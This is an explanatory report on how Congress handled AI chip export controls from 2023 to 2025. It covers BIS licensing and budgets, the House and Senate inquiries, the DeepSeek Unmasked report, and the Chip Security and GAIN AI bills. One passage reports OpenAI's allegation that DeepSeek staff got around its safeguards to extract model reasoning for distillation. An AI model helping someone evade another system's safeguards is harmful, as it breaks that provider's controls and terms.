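# Congressional action on AI chip export controls, 2023–2025

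## How chip exports are licensed, and Congress's scrutiny of the agency in charge from 2023

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require companies to get the government's permission to sell their most powerful processors to China and some other countries. The aim is to keep China from using them to build weapons and surveillance systems. The executive branch wrote these rules, beginning in October 2022, and Congress had almost no part in the details. From 2023 to 2025, members of both parties sought a larger role, beginning by scrutinizing the agency that runs the controls.

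The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses chip exports. It controls "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The previous statute lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers for 17 years, according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). ECRA made the authority permanent and left the choice of what to control, and how strictly, largely to the executive branch.

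An export license is permission to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, explained in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS shares applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and each makes its own recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair, a BIS official, decides cases involving most kinds of goods. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, who vote on the case. Further appeals can go to cabinet members and finally to the president.

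Whether a chip needs a license for China depends mainly on its total processing performance and its performance density. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 8,000. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's applicable area in square millimeters, so the same chip at 800 square millimeters has a density of 10. Since October 2023, the strictest category has included any AI chip with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and any with at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine.

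Congress can change this system in four ways. It can pass a statute, usually by amending ECRA. Such bills go through the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. It can attach a measure to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. It can raise or cut BIS's budget. It can also investigate by holding hearings, demanding records and publishing the results.

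The defense bill matters because it passes every year. Kraus observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened inside it. The Armed Services Committee of each chamber drafts a version. On the floor, a member can try to add an unrelated measure through a separate vote or through the manager's amendment, a package that the bill's leaders have agreed on and the chamber adopts whole. Negotiators from the House and Senate then merge the two versions. They can drop anything, including text that one chamber has passed, and both chambers vote on the result without further amendment.

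The executive branch changed the rules repeatedly without a vote in Congress. BIS issued the first broad chip rule in October 2022, tightened it in October 2023 and updated the technical specifications in 2024. It published these as "interim final" rules, which it could enforce before the public had finished commenting, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024). In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, a tiered system for chip sales worldwide. The Trump administration rescinded it in May before companies had to comply, according to *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a trade lawyer's commentary published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In April 2025 the new administration also imposed a license requirement on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit the rules for China. In July it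 reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant the licenses.

### The House's 90-day review

Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, promised to spend 90 days reviewing BIS and to study whether export controls belonged in a different agency if his party won the House in 2022 and he became chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* (2022). C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual-use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023) reported that his staff were reviewing licensing data by late January 2023, and that McCaul complained that BIS had declined fewer than 1 percent of licenses in an earlier batch. He released the results of the review on December 7.

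The committee's Republican staff interviewed current and former officials, many of them unnamed, and combined their accounts with public sources and BIS records. McCaul had asked BIS in November 2020 for every licensing decision on Chinese companies on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS sent a first batch of records in May 2021, covering only the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and a second in January 2023.

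The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) used this material to argue that BIS was far too lenient. In 2020, nearly 98 percent of exports to China of items on the government's control list shipped without a license. In 2021, BIS approved nearly 90 percent of the license applications it received for such items. Companies on the Entity List are supposed to face a "presumption of denial", yet between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved licenses worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC. In the first three months of 2022, it approved licenses worth more than $23 billion for listed Chinese companies and denied 8 percent of applications.

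These sums are the most that companies were licensed to ship, and actual sales can be much lower. Most of the data also predates October 2022, and the staff noted that BIS had no controls on sales of graphics processors to China until then. The record is good evidence of how the agency treated Chinese buyers in general, but weak evidence of how it handled AI chips once there were rules for them.

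The staff also argued that BIS overrode the national security departments. In fiscal 2019 the Operating Committee received 380 disputed applications and made 179 decisions without consensus, up from 112 two years earlier. Twenty-three of those decisions went against the majority of the departments. That is a small number for an agency that handled more than 41,000 applications in fiscal 2021, but the staff argued that short deadlines kept other departments from appealing more often.

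Checks inside China appeared even weaker. BIS inspectors there made an average of 55 visits a year between 2016 and 2021, compared with roughly 4,000 active licenses. Under a 2004 agreement, they had to request a visit within 180 days of shipment and get China's consent, and the wait could exceed 100 days. The staff wrote that an inspection should ideally follow within 24 hours.

Under their recommendations, the Operating Committee would decide every case by majority vote. BIS would refuse all exports to China of items controlled for national security, and it would define "presumption of denial" to mean denial in essentially every case. An Entity List designation would cover a company's whole corporate network. Congress would lower the standard for criminal prosecution, which requires proof that a violation was willful, and let BIS charge fees on some licenses to pay for enforcement.

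One of the staff's more modest proposals, regular reports to Congress on licenses for listed companies, became law in August 2025, when President Trump signed a bill requiring them every year. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* pointed out that the committees could already request all of this information. BIS now has to send it without being asked, which matters given how long McCaul waited.

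The agency's defenders were already arguing before the review appeared that BIS lacked resources. At a House hearing in May 2023, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, said the demands on the agency were "radically and substantially different" from those of his own time there. He wanted Congress to at least double its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). McCaul's staff collected evidence for and against this view. One former official recalled only one colleague proficient in Mandarin, and Matt Borman, a serving official, said BIS spent "100 percent of our time on Russia sanctions, another 100 percent on China". The staff answered that BIS had failed to make such hiring a priority or to ask for enough money. When two assistant secretaries, Thea Kendler and Matthew Axelrod, testified five days after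 the review's release, members barely discussed resources. They mostly asked about a deal over an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*.

### The Senate inquiry into enforcement

In September 2023, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began asking why American semiconductors kept turning up in Russian weapons used in Ukraine. The inquiry led it to examine BIS. Over 15 months, its staff reviewed thousands of pages of records from BIS and four chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments), received briefings from officials, and had BIS demonstrate its computer systems in person. The subcommittee's Democratic majority published its conclusions about the agency in December 2024 in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War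 in Ukraine*.

The staff blamed Congress first, because BIS's inflation-adjusted budget for core export control work had stayed essentially flat since 2010 while the number of license applications it handled each year had grown from about 20,000 to more than 40,000. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, in nine countries. About a quarter of their inspections found a violation or something they could not verify, so the inspections were worth making, but there were too few. American chip exports to Armenia by the four companies were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021, but BIS made only five Russia-related checks there in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, and none in neighboring Georgia.

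The agency's computers dated from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a search for "Inc." missed a firm entered as "Incorporated". Several analysts ran overlapping searches and compared their spreadsheets to get a full answer.

But the subcommittee's staff did not accept a lack of money as a full excuse. Congress has exempted BIS from most of the procedural law that binds other regulators, and the staff found that the agency had not used much of this freedom. It let semiconductor companies design their own compliance programs and reviewed only four of them from fiscal 2022 to May 2024. Its regulations count "awareness of a high probability" of a violation as knowledge, which allows heavier penalties when a company ignores warning signs, but BIS had never brought a case on that basis. BIS also worried that the subcommittee's requests for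 records would discourage the companies from cooperating voluntarily. The staff remarked that this put a regulator in the position of asking Congress for less scrutiny of the firms it regulates.

The staff recommended that Congress give BIS the sum it said it needed, about $75 million more a year and a one-time $100 million for technology. In return, BIS would impose larger fines, bring cases on the "high probability" standard, set mandatory elements for compliance programs and require regular outside reviews. Blumenthal (2024) also asked the Commerce secretary to investigate Texas Instruments over alleged compliance failures. Most of the inquiry's own evidence concerned ordinary chips bound for Russia. The staff relied on press reports for the smuggling of AI chips into China, though too few officers and old databases hampered enforcement in both cases.

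### Did the work outgrow the money?

GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's appropriation rose 52 percent after inflation between fiscal 2013 and 2024. The number of license applications BIS processed rose 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. By those totals, its funding and licensing work grew at about the same rate.

Of the 182 new positions, however, 104 went to an office created in 2022 that protects American communications and computer networks from foreign suppliers and has little to do with exports. The enforcement staff grew from 171 positions to 247. The part of BIS that reviews licenses had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. So the defenders are right about the licensing staff in particular, while the case for more enforcement staff rests mainly on the Russia and China rules, which require closer scrutiny of each shipment.

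BIS had done little to show how many people it needed. Its last bureau-wide workforce plan dated from 2016, and it did not supply the model behind a newer estimate when GAO asked for it. GAO's findings also partly supported McCaul's complaint about the other departments. Defense officials said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses without consulting them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and called those conditions redundant or irrelevant. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including a long-term staffing plan and consultation before BIS changes a license's conditions.

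A larger budget would not by itself have changed the approval rates, because a bigger staff would still have approved most applications under BIS's regulations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee noted that those regulations contained a "general policy of approval" for many controlled goods if the Chinese buyer was civilian.

### Budgets and the Kessler hearings

Congress gave BIS $141 million for fiscal 2022, plus $22.1 million in emergency funding related to Ukraine. The regular appropriation rose to $191 million for fiscal 2023 and stayed there through fiscal 2025, while the number of chip rules grew.

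The Trump administration requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026 while cutting many other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the request before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on June 12, 2025, as a matter of national security in the AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, supported the increase but said export controls alone would not win that race, Axios reported.

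Most of the new money was for enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted 193 more special agents. It put its agents' average caseload at 26 in one passage of the request and 23 in another, while agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically carry 6 to 10 cases. The bureau also wanted to add 18 export control officers to the 12 it then had abroad. It sought 19 technical staff for the licensing side, mainly to support enforcement.

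Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of license applications were stuck at BIS, and an official described the backlog as the longest in more than three decades. Reuters's sources attributed it to turmoil inside BIS. Exporters had the opposite complaint from McCaul's, since they could get no answer at all.

The House Appropriations Committee proposed the full $303 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Export Compliance Daily reported in *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) that the Senate committee approved $211 million. The final act, which Trump signed in January 2026, provided $235 million, a $44 million increase, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. That increase was less than half of what BIS had sought.

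The administration raised its request for BIS to $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a trade law firm's summary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. The House Appropriations Committee again matched the request, according to its *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*.

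By then the head of BIS was repeating its critics' charge, at least about his predecessors. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that July, Kessler (2026) said that officials before the Trump administration had been "rubber-stamping" licenses and that penalties had been anemic. He said penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and cited a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials. Blumenthal's staff had called for large fines like these. The comparison makes his record look somewhat better than it is, because 2024 was a low year. In April 2023 BIS had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei.

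Kessler also told the committee that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He said 25 of them were overseas and he wanted 65. That count may cover a broader category than the previous year's 12 export control officers. Members of both parties pressed him on gaps in enforcement and on the stalled Entity List. According to Legis1, which covers Congress, the hearing also produced the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, had begun shipping to China.

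## The House Select Committee's investigations and the chip-tracking bill, 2023 to 2025

The House created its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, often called the House Select Committee on China, in January 2023. The committee can investigate and make recommendations, but unlike McCaul's committee, it cannot advance bills, so it has to persuade other committees or the Commerce Department to act. Its work on chips came to focus on Nvidia and DeepSeek, one of Nvidia's Chinese customers.

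The House Select Committee on China began with a plan much broader than chip controls, *Reset, Prevent, Build*, which it adopted in December 2023. Most of the plan's more than 150 recommendations concerned trade and investment, but one of its three parts aimed to cut off the American money and technology that help China's military, according to the committee's *Select Committee Adopts Proposal to Reset Economic Relationship*.

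The members took the October 2022 chip rule as their model because it covered all of China, not just named companies. They wanted Congress to require the Commerce Department to write "country-wide" controls for other technologies and to deny licenses for anything controlled on national security grounds. McCaul's staff made nearly the same demand that month. The Select Committee also wanted license requirements to cover the subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. It wanted limits on remote use of chips, since a Chinese company can rent time on a chip that never enters China. American cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report any from China that rented large amounts of computing power.

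Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in *Noteworthy* (2024). Tim Fist considered the cloud proposal balanced but warned that it could grow into a ban on all Chinese users, which might reduce US leverage and speed up the development of rival Chinese chips. Emily Kilcrease was more critical of a proposed review of every product in the export rules' catch-all category, which she pointed out would include toothbrushes and her daughter's Taylor Swift poster.

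### DeepSeek Unmasked

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering and came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, far below what American companies were spending, and technology stocks fell sharply. People in Washington wanted to know how a company cut off from the best American chips had built such a model.

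The leaders of the House Select Committee on China, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar and Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, suspected that the controls had gaps. Within days they sent the Trump administration a letter asking it to consider restricting the H20, Reuters reported. In the letter, they noted that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter, although most of the goods went to users elsewhere.

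On April 16 the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. It accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and running on restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

The committee wrote that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. The number comes from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek Debates* presented it as the number its writers "believe" DeepSeek could use. The legal position differed for each type of chip.

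| Chip | Estimated number | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, when High-Flyer bought them in 2021 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until BIS tightened its rules in October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until the license requirement of April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Not without a license |

Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, clearly suggest evasion. The H800s would also suggest it if DeepSeek got them after October 2023, but the committee gave no purchase dates. It also did not publish any invoices, shipping records or testimony showing how any of the chips reached the company. Its summary called the chips "currently restricted", which was accurate by mid-April 2025, but did not mention that Nvidia could at one time sell most of them legally.

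The House Select Committee on China made a stronger claim in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which said DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". But owning a large stock of chips doesn't mean using all of them to build one model. Patel and colleagues explained that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, and that the two used them for trading and research as well as for training and running models. DeepSeek's technical paper described training V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s. Patel and colleagues noted that the widely cited low cost covered only this kind of final run, not the experiments before it, so the company certainly needed more than 2,048 chips.

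Much of the committee's anger was about legal sales. It cited press accounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had his engineers design a chip just inside the 2022 limits, and that they did so within about a month of the announcement. The H800 had the same computing power as the H100 but slower connections to other chips, according to Patel and colleagues. This is good evidence that BIS drew its line in the wrong place, but it does not show that anyone broke the law.

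The committee's evidence of smuggling came mostly from Singapore. Nvidia's revenue from Singapore had risen as the share from China fell, yet shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of the company's revenue. The committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting chips sold through the city. But a gap between billing and shipping also appears when multinational companies pay through a Singapore office, so the figures cannot show whether chips were diverted.

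The committee also wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The sources in its endnotes only partly support this. One news story reported that police had broken up a ring smuggling Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the story cited for the charges was about fraud that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. In a third story, a minister said the servers involved "may contain" Nvidia chips. The committee pointed out that the arrests came after its January letter, but offered no evidence that the letter had prompted them.

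The committee had better evidence for part of its charge about user data. DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored data in China, where the law can compel companies to share it with the authorities. Researchers at the security firm Feroot also found code in the login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned company barred from the US market. The committee concluded that the app was a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering, though it had conceded a few paragraphs earlier that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed". The committee showed that the Chinese government could get the data, which is a serious risk, but not that the government had done so.

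On censorship, the committee cited a test by the software company Promptfoo in which DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive subjects 85 percent of the time. The press release gave the figure as more than 85 percent of DeepSeek's responses, without limiting it to politically sensitive subjects.

The accusation of copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This saves money and may save chips, because the developer of the first model has already done some of the expensive work. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. It said they had also used its models to grade answers and filter training data, and that R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled those of its own models. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI.

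The committee called distillation "highly likely" and described DeepSeek staff buying dozens of accounts under aliases, though it cited no document for that detail. OpenAI was well placed to know how people had used its service, but as a competitor it had an interest in the outcome. The committee called the practice theft and "unlawful", but the only specific breach it identified was of OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the committee and said the copying had continued over the past year, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favors tougher policy toward China.

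The committee made recommendations that went well beyond DeepSeek. It wanted more money for BIS, controls on the H20 and similar chips, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and restrictions on remote access. It proposed letting whistleblowers who reported violations receive a share of the penalties and barring federal agencies from buying Chinese AI models. It also wanted the head of the Defense Department office that reviews export licenses to become a Senate-confirmed official equal in rank to an under secretary, which would strengthen the Pentagon in its disputes with BIS. Exporters would have to install a means of checking a chip's location before they could get a license to sell it in countries with a high risk of diversion.

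Just before the committee published its findings, Nvidia disclosed that the administration's new license requirement for the H20 would cost it up to $5.5 billion.

### Questions for Nvidia and the fight over the H20

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi sent Nvidia a letter the same day. They asked for information on every customer in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and on who was actually using the chips, particularly in Malaysia and Singapore (Claims Journal, 2025). Nvidia had until April 30 to respond. It said publicly that it followed the government's directions "to the letter" and that products billed to Singapore went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, "not to China". A month later, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China (Droulers, 2025).

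In July the administration told Nvidia it would allow H20 sales after all, and the committee's leaders objected separately. Moolenaar argued in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) that officials should compare the H20 with the chips China could make for itself in large numbers. Defenders of the sales had compared it with the much stronger chips Americans could buy. Kessler had estimated that Huawei could produce about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies expected to install more than 14 million. The H20 also had more memory bandwidth than Huawei's chips, which matters greatly when a trained model answers questions.

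He proposed a floating limit, set slightly above the best Chinese chips. It would rise as Chinese companies improved, so American companies would not lose sales of products that China could already replace. But BIS would need good, current information on the quality and quantity of Chinese production, and officials disagreed about both. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that Huawei already had an equivalent chip.

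Moolenaar also argued that some H20 sales might break a separate rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. He estimated that a cluster of about 4,550 H20s would cross the rule's threshold, and thought Tencent had almost certainly used one that large. He overstated the committee's April findings on DeepSeek, writing that its report had "detailed" how H20s directly enabled R1, when the report had only cited an outside estimate that included 30,000 H20s.

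In a letter, Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had traded away a security measure (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Bessent had called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip" in talks with China. In June, however, Kessler had told Meeks under oath that BIS imposed controls for national security and foreign policy reasons. The two Democrats argued that the administration had either misled Congress in April about why it restricted the chip or was misleading it now. They wrote that they no longer had confidence that it was following the process Congress set in ECRA.

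The letters did not stop the sales policy. In October the committee published the results of a months-long investigation into chipmaking equipment. China's access to this equipment will largely determine how fast Huawei's output can grow. The committee found that $38 billion of it went to China in one year, some of it from American companies, MeriTalk reported. By December the committee was responding to a larger concession, the administration's decision to allow sales of the H200. Moolenaar (2025) asked Lutnick for the analysis behind the decision and warned that China could get "potentially millions of chips" that were generations ahead of its own.

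Parts of the documents Nvidia had given the committee became public the next month. In a letter to Lutnick on January 28, 2026, Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of H800s (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In the records he quoted, Nvidia credited an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and boasted that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours for its full training. Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model for its own business customers.

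The records show a closer relationship than the public had known about. But both phrases Moolenaar quoted on training efficiency also appear in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical paper, where the company used them to describe its own work. Nvidia's staff may have been repeating a customer's results. The quotations alone are not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from Nvidia.

Moolenaar conceded that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. Chinese military hospitals and mobilization offices had since reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models, and the new H200 rule required exporters to certify that their chips would not serve military users. Moolenaar argued that such a certificate was worth little if Nvidia could not have known where DeepSeek's work would end up. He wanted BIS to enforce the rule strictly,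 even if that meant no H200s went to China.

### The Chip Security Act

An export license can name a buyer and a location, but BIS had very few people abroad to check that the chips were still there. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) on May 8, 2025, three weeks after the Select Committee recommended location checks. Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced a House version, H.R. 3447, the following week, with Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi among its sponsors.

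The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers AI chips in the main export control categories, computers that contain them, and any successor categories. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce secretary would have to require each product to have a way to verify its location before it is exported. The requirement would apply to exports to every foreign country, including close allies, so it is much broader than the Select Committee's proposal. The method could use software, firmware, hardware or a physical device, as long as it was feasible when the bill became law. This condition would probably rule out any method that required Nvidia to redesign its chips.

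One method that needs no satellite signal uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a response that only it could have produced, and the server times the round trip. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server:

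distance ≤ 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If a company says its chips are in Singapore, a server there can test the claim by timing a chip's reply. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a 10-millisecond reply would rule it out. A slow reply would prove much less, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. Servers in several cities can narrow the area, though not to a particular building. The check also does not identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

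Exporters with a license or other authorization would have to report promptly to BIS if they got credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location on their application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The bill sets no standard for how actively they must look for such information. The requirement works best for licensed sales, because without an application there is no stated location or user to check against.

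The secretary could keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. BIS could then use the register to decide where to send its few inspectors, instead of relying on tips and paperwork.

Within a year, the Commerce and Defense departments would study what further safeguards to require, including ways to verify what work a chip is doing and to change how it functions if someone obtains it illegally. They would have to estimate costs, effects on performance and the risk of creating new vulnerabilities. Any measures the secretary found appropriate would become mandatory within two years of the study. Commerce would also report annually for three years on new technology and on whether chips with good safeguards could go to more countries under looser rules.

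Nvidia objected mainly that such features would make its products less secure. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that building "backdoors" or "kill switches" into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. A shared weakness could expose hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. The features could also hurt Nvidia's sales. Days before Reber's statement, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Customers elsewhere could also worry that an American company, or the US government, was watching their data centers.

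Part of the sponsors' reply is in the bill, where they wrote that tracking would protect buyers from theft and tampering and could let the government approve larger shipments with fewer delays. The first stage requires only that a chip's location can be verified, not that the chip can be switched off remotely. Reber's warning applies better to the study, because changing how a stolen chip functions could well mean disabling it. The sponsors asked for that risk to be assessed before any such requirement, but the secretary could impose one without another vote in Congress.

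An Nvidia product has since made it harder to argue that checking location is impractical. In December 2025 the company previewed optional software that would let data centers monitor their chips, and an Nvidia official said it could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. The service became Fleet Intelligence in 2026. Nvidia stresses that customers install the software themselves and that it cannot control their chips. It would be of little use against diversion, because a smuggler can choose not to install it.

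Huang's assurances about diversion had also become harder to defend. In 2026, after a smuggling case involving Super Micro servers, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren called for a halt to exports and suggested that Huang might have misled lawmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. Nvidia said it had known nothing about the scheme and that existing enforcement was "rigorous and effective". The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the House version of the Chip Security Act, which then became part of the debate over the fiscal 2027 defense bill.

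## The GAIN AI Act in the defense bill debate of 2025

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have required chip companies to offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it on September 2, 2025, as amendment SA 3714 to the Senate's defense bill. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, concerns what happens to chips after export.

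The sponsors were responding to Trump's decision to allow H20 sales, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. The White House opposed the Act even though Banks presented it as an "America First" measure, which should have made it harder to oppose.

### How the right of first refusal would have worked

The amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, began by requiring a license to export an advanced AI chip or a product containing one. It exempted three country groups in the export rules (A:4, A:5 and A:6), which include Britain, Germany, Japan and most other US allies.

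Much stricter conditions applied to sales in countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and in "countries of concern". A country of concern was one that the Director of National Intelligence believed hosted or intended to host a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country.

Suppose Nvidia decided to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud company for $12,000 each. It would first have to publish a notice with the price and quantity on an online portal that BIS would set up. American buyers would then have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms. If a startup asked for 1,000 and a university for 2,000, Nvidia would have to put them ahead of the Chinese company, which could get at most 7,000.

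Nvidia would then apply for a license for the remaining chips. It would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the H20 or a "comparable" chip, did not foresee the sale creating such a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers, and was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans got. BIS would have to deny any application without these certifications and could still deny one that had them.

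The backlog certificate would probably have blocked more sales than the public offer. Even if no American buyer wanted an H20, an unfilled American order for a comparable chip would have stopped the sale. The amendment did not define "comparable", so the certificate's effect depended heavily on whether BIS would treat Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and much stronger line of chips, as comparable to the H20.

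SA 3714 would have given Americans priority only over buyers in embargoed countries and countries of concern, because the public offer and the certificates applied only to those countries. Some coverage suggested a broader priority. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) incorrectly reported that companies would have to serve Americans before buyers in Europe and Britain. A buyer in Malaysia, which is outside the exempt groups, would have needed a license, but Nvidia would not have had to offer its chips to Americans first unless Malaysia became a country of concern.

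### Which chips the amendment covered

A chip counted as advanced under SA 3714 if it met any one of three technical thresholds. Two used total processing performance and performance density. The third used bandwidth, meaning how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory or to other chips.

The H20 performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368. Its die area is about 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of 2.9.

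| Threshold in SA 3714 | The H20 | Does it meet the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
| Performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 | No |
| Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 | About 4,000 for memory and 900 for interconnect | Yes |

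The Act covers the H20, the chip that prompted it, only because of the bandwidth threshold, which the chip exceeds by a wide margin. Nvidia had cut the chip's computing power but kept its memory fast.

The amendment also stated that the United States should deny export licenses for the most powerful chips, including any with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. This mattered because a right of first refusal does not permanently keep any chip out of China. If demand fell and American buyers declined Nvidia's best chips, Nvidia could apply to sell them to a Chinese company. Under the 4,800 policy, BIS would still refuse a license for the H100, which scores about 16,000.

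But the policy was only a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that BIS could legally ignore. It also did not name any countries, which may be why Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia could no longer export such chips anywhere. The Act itself required no license for sales to the exempt allies, so it would not have created any applications for BIS to deny.

### The Senate vote and the later versions

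The Senate passed its defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on October 9. The vote is weak evidence of support for the Act, because senators were voting on the whole defense bill and the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists no separate vote on the Act. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, had put the text in his manager's amendment, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* described the amendment package as "noncontroversial", although the White House and the chip industry had already been trying to get the Act removed.

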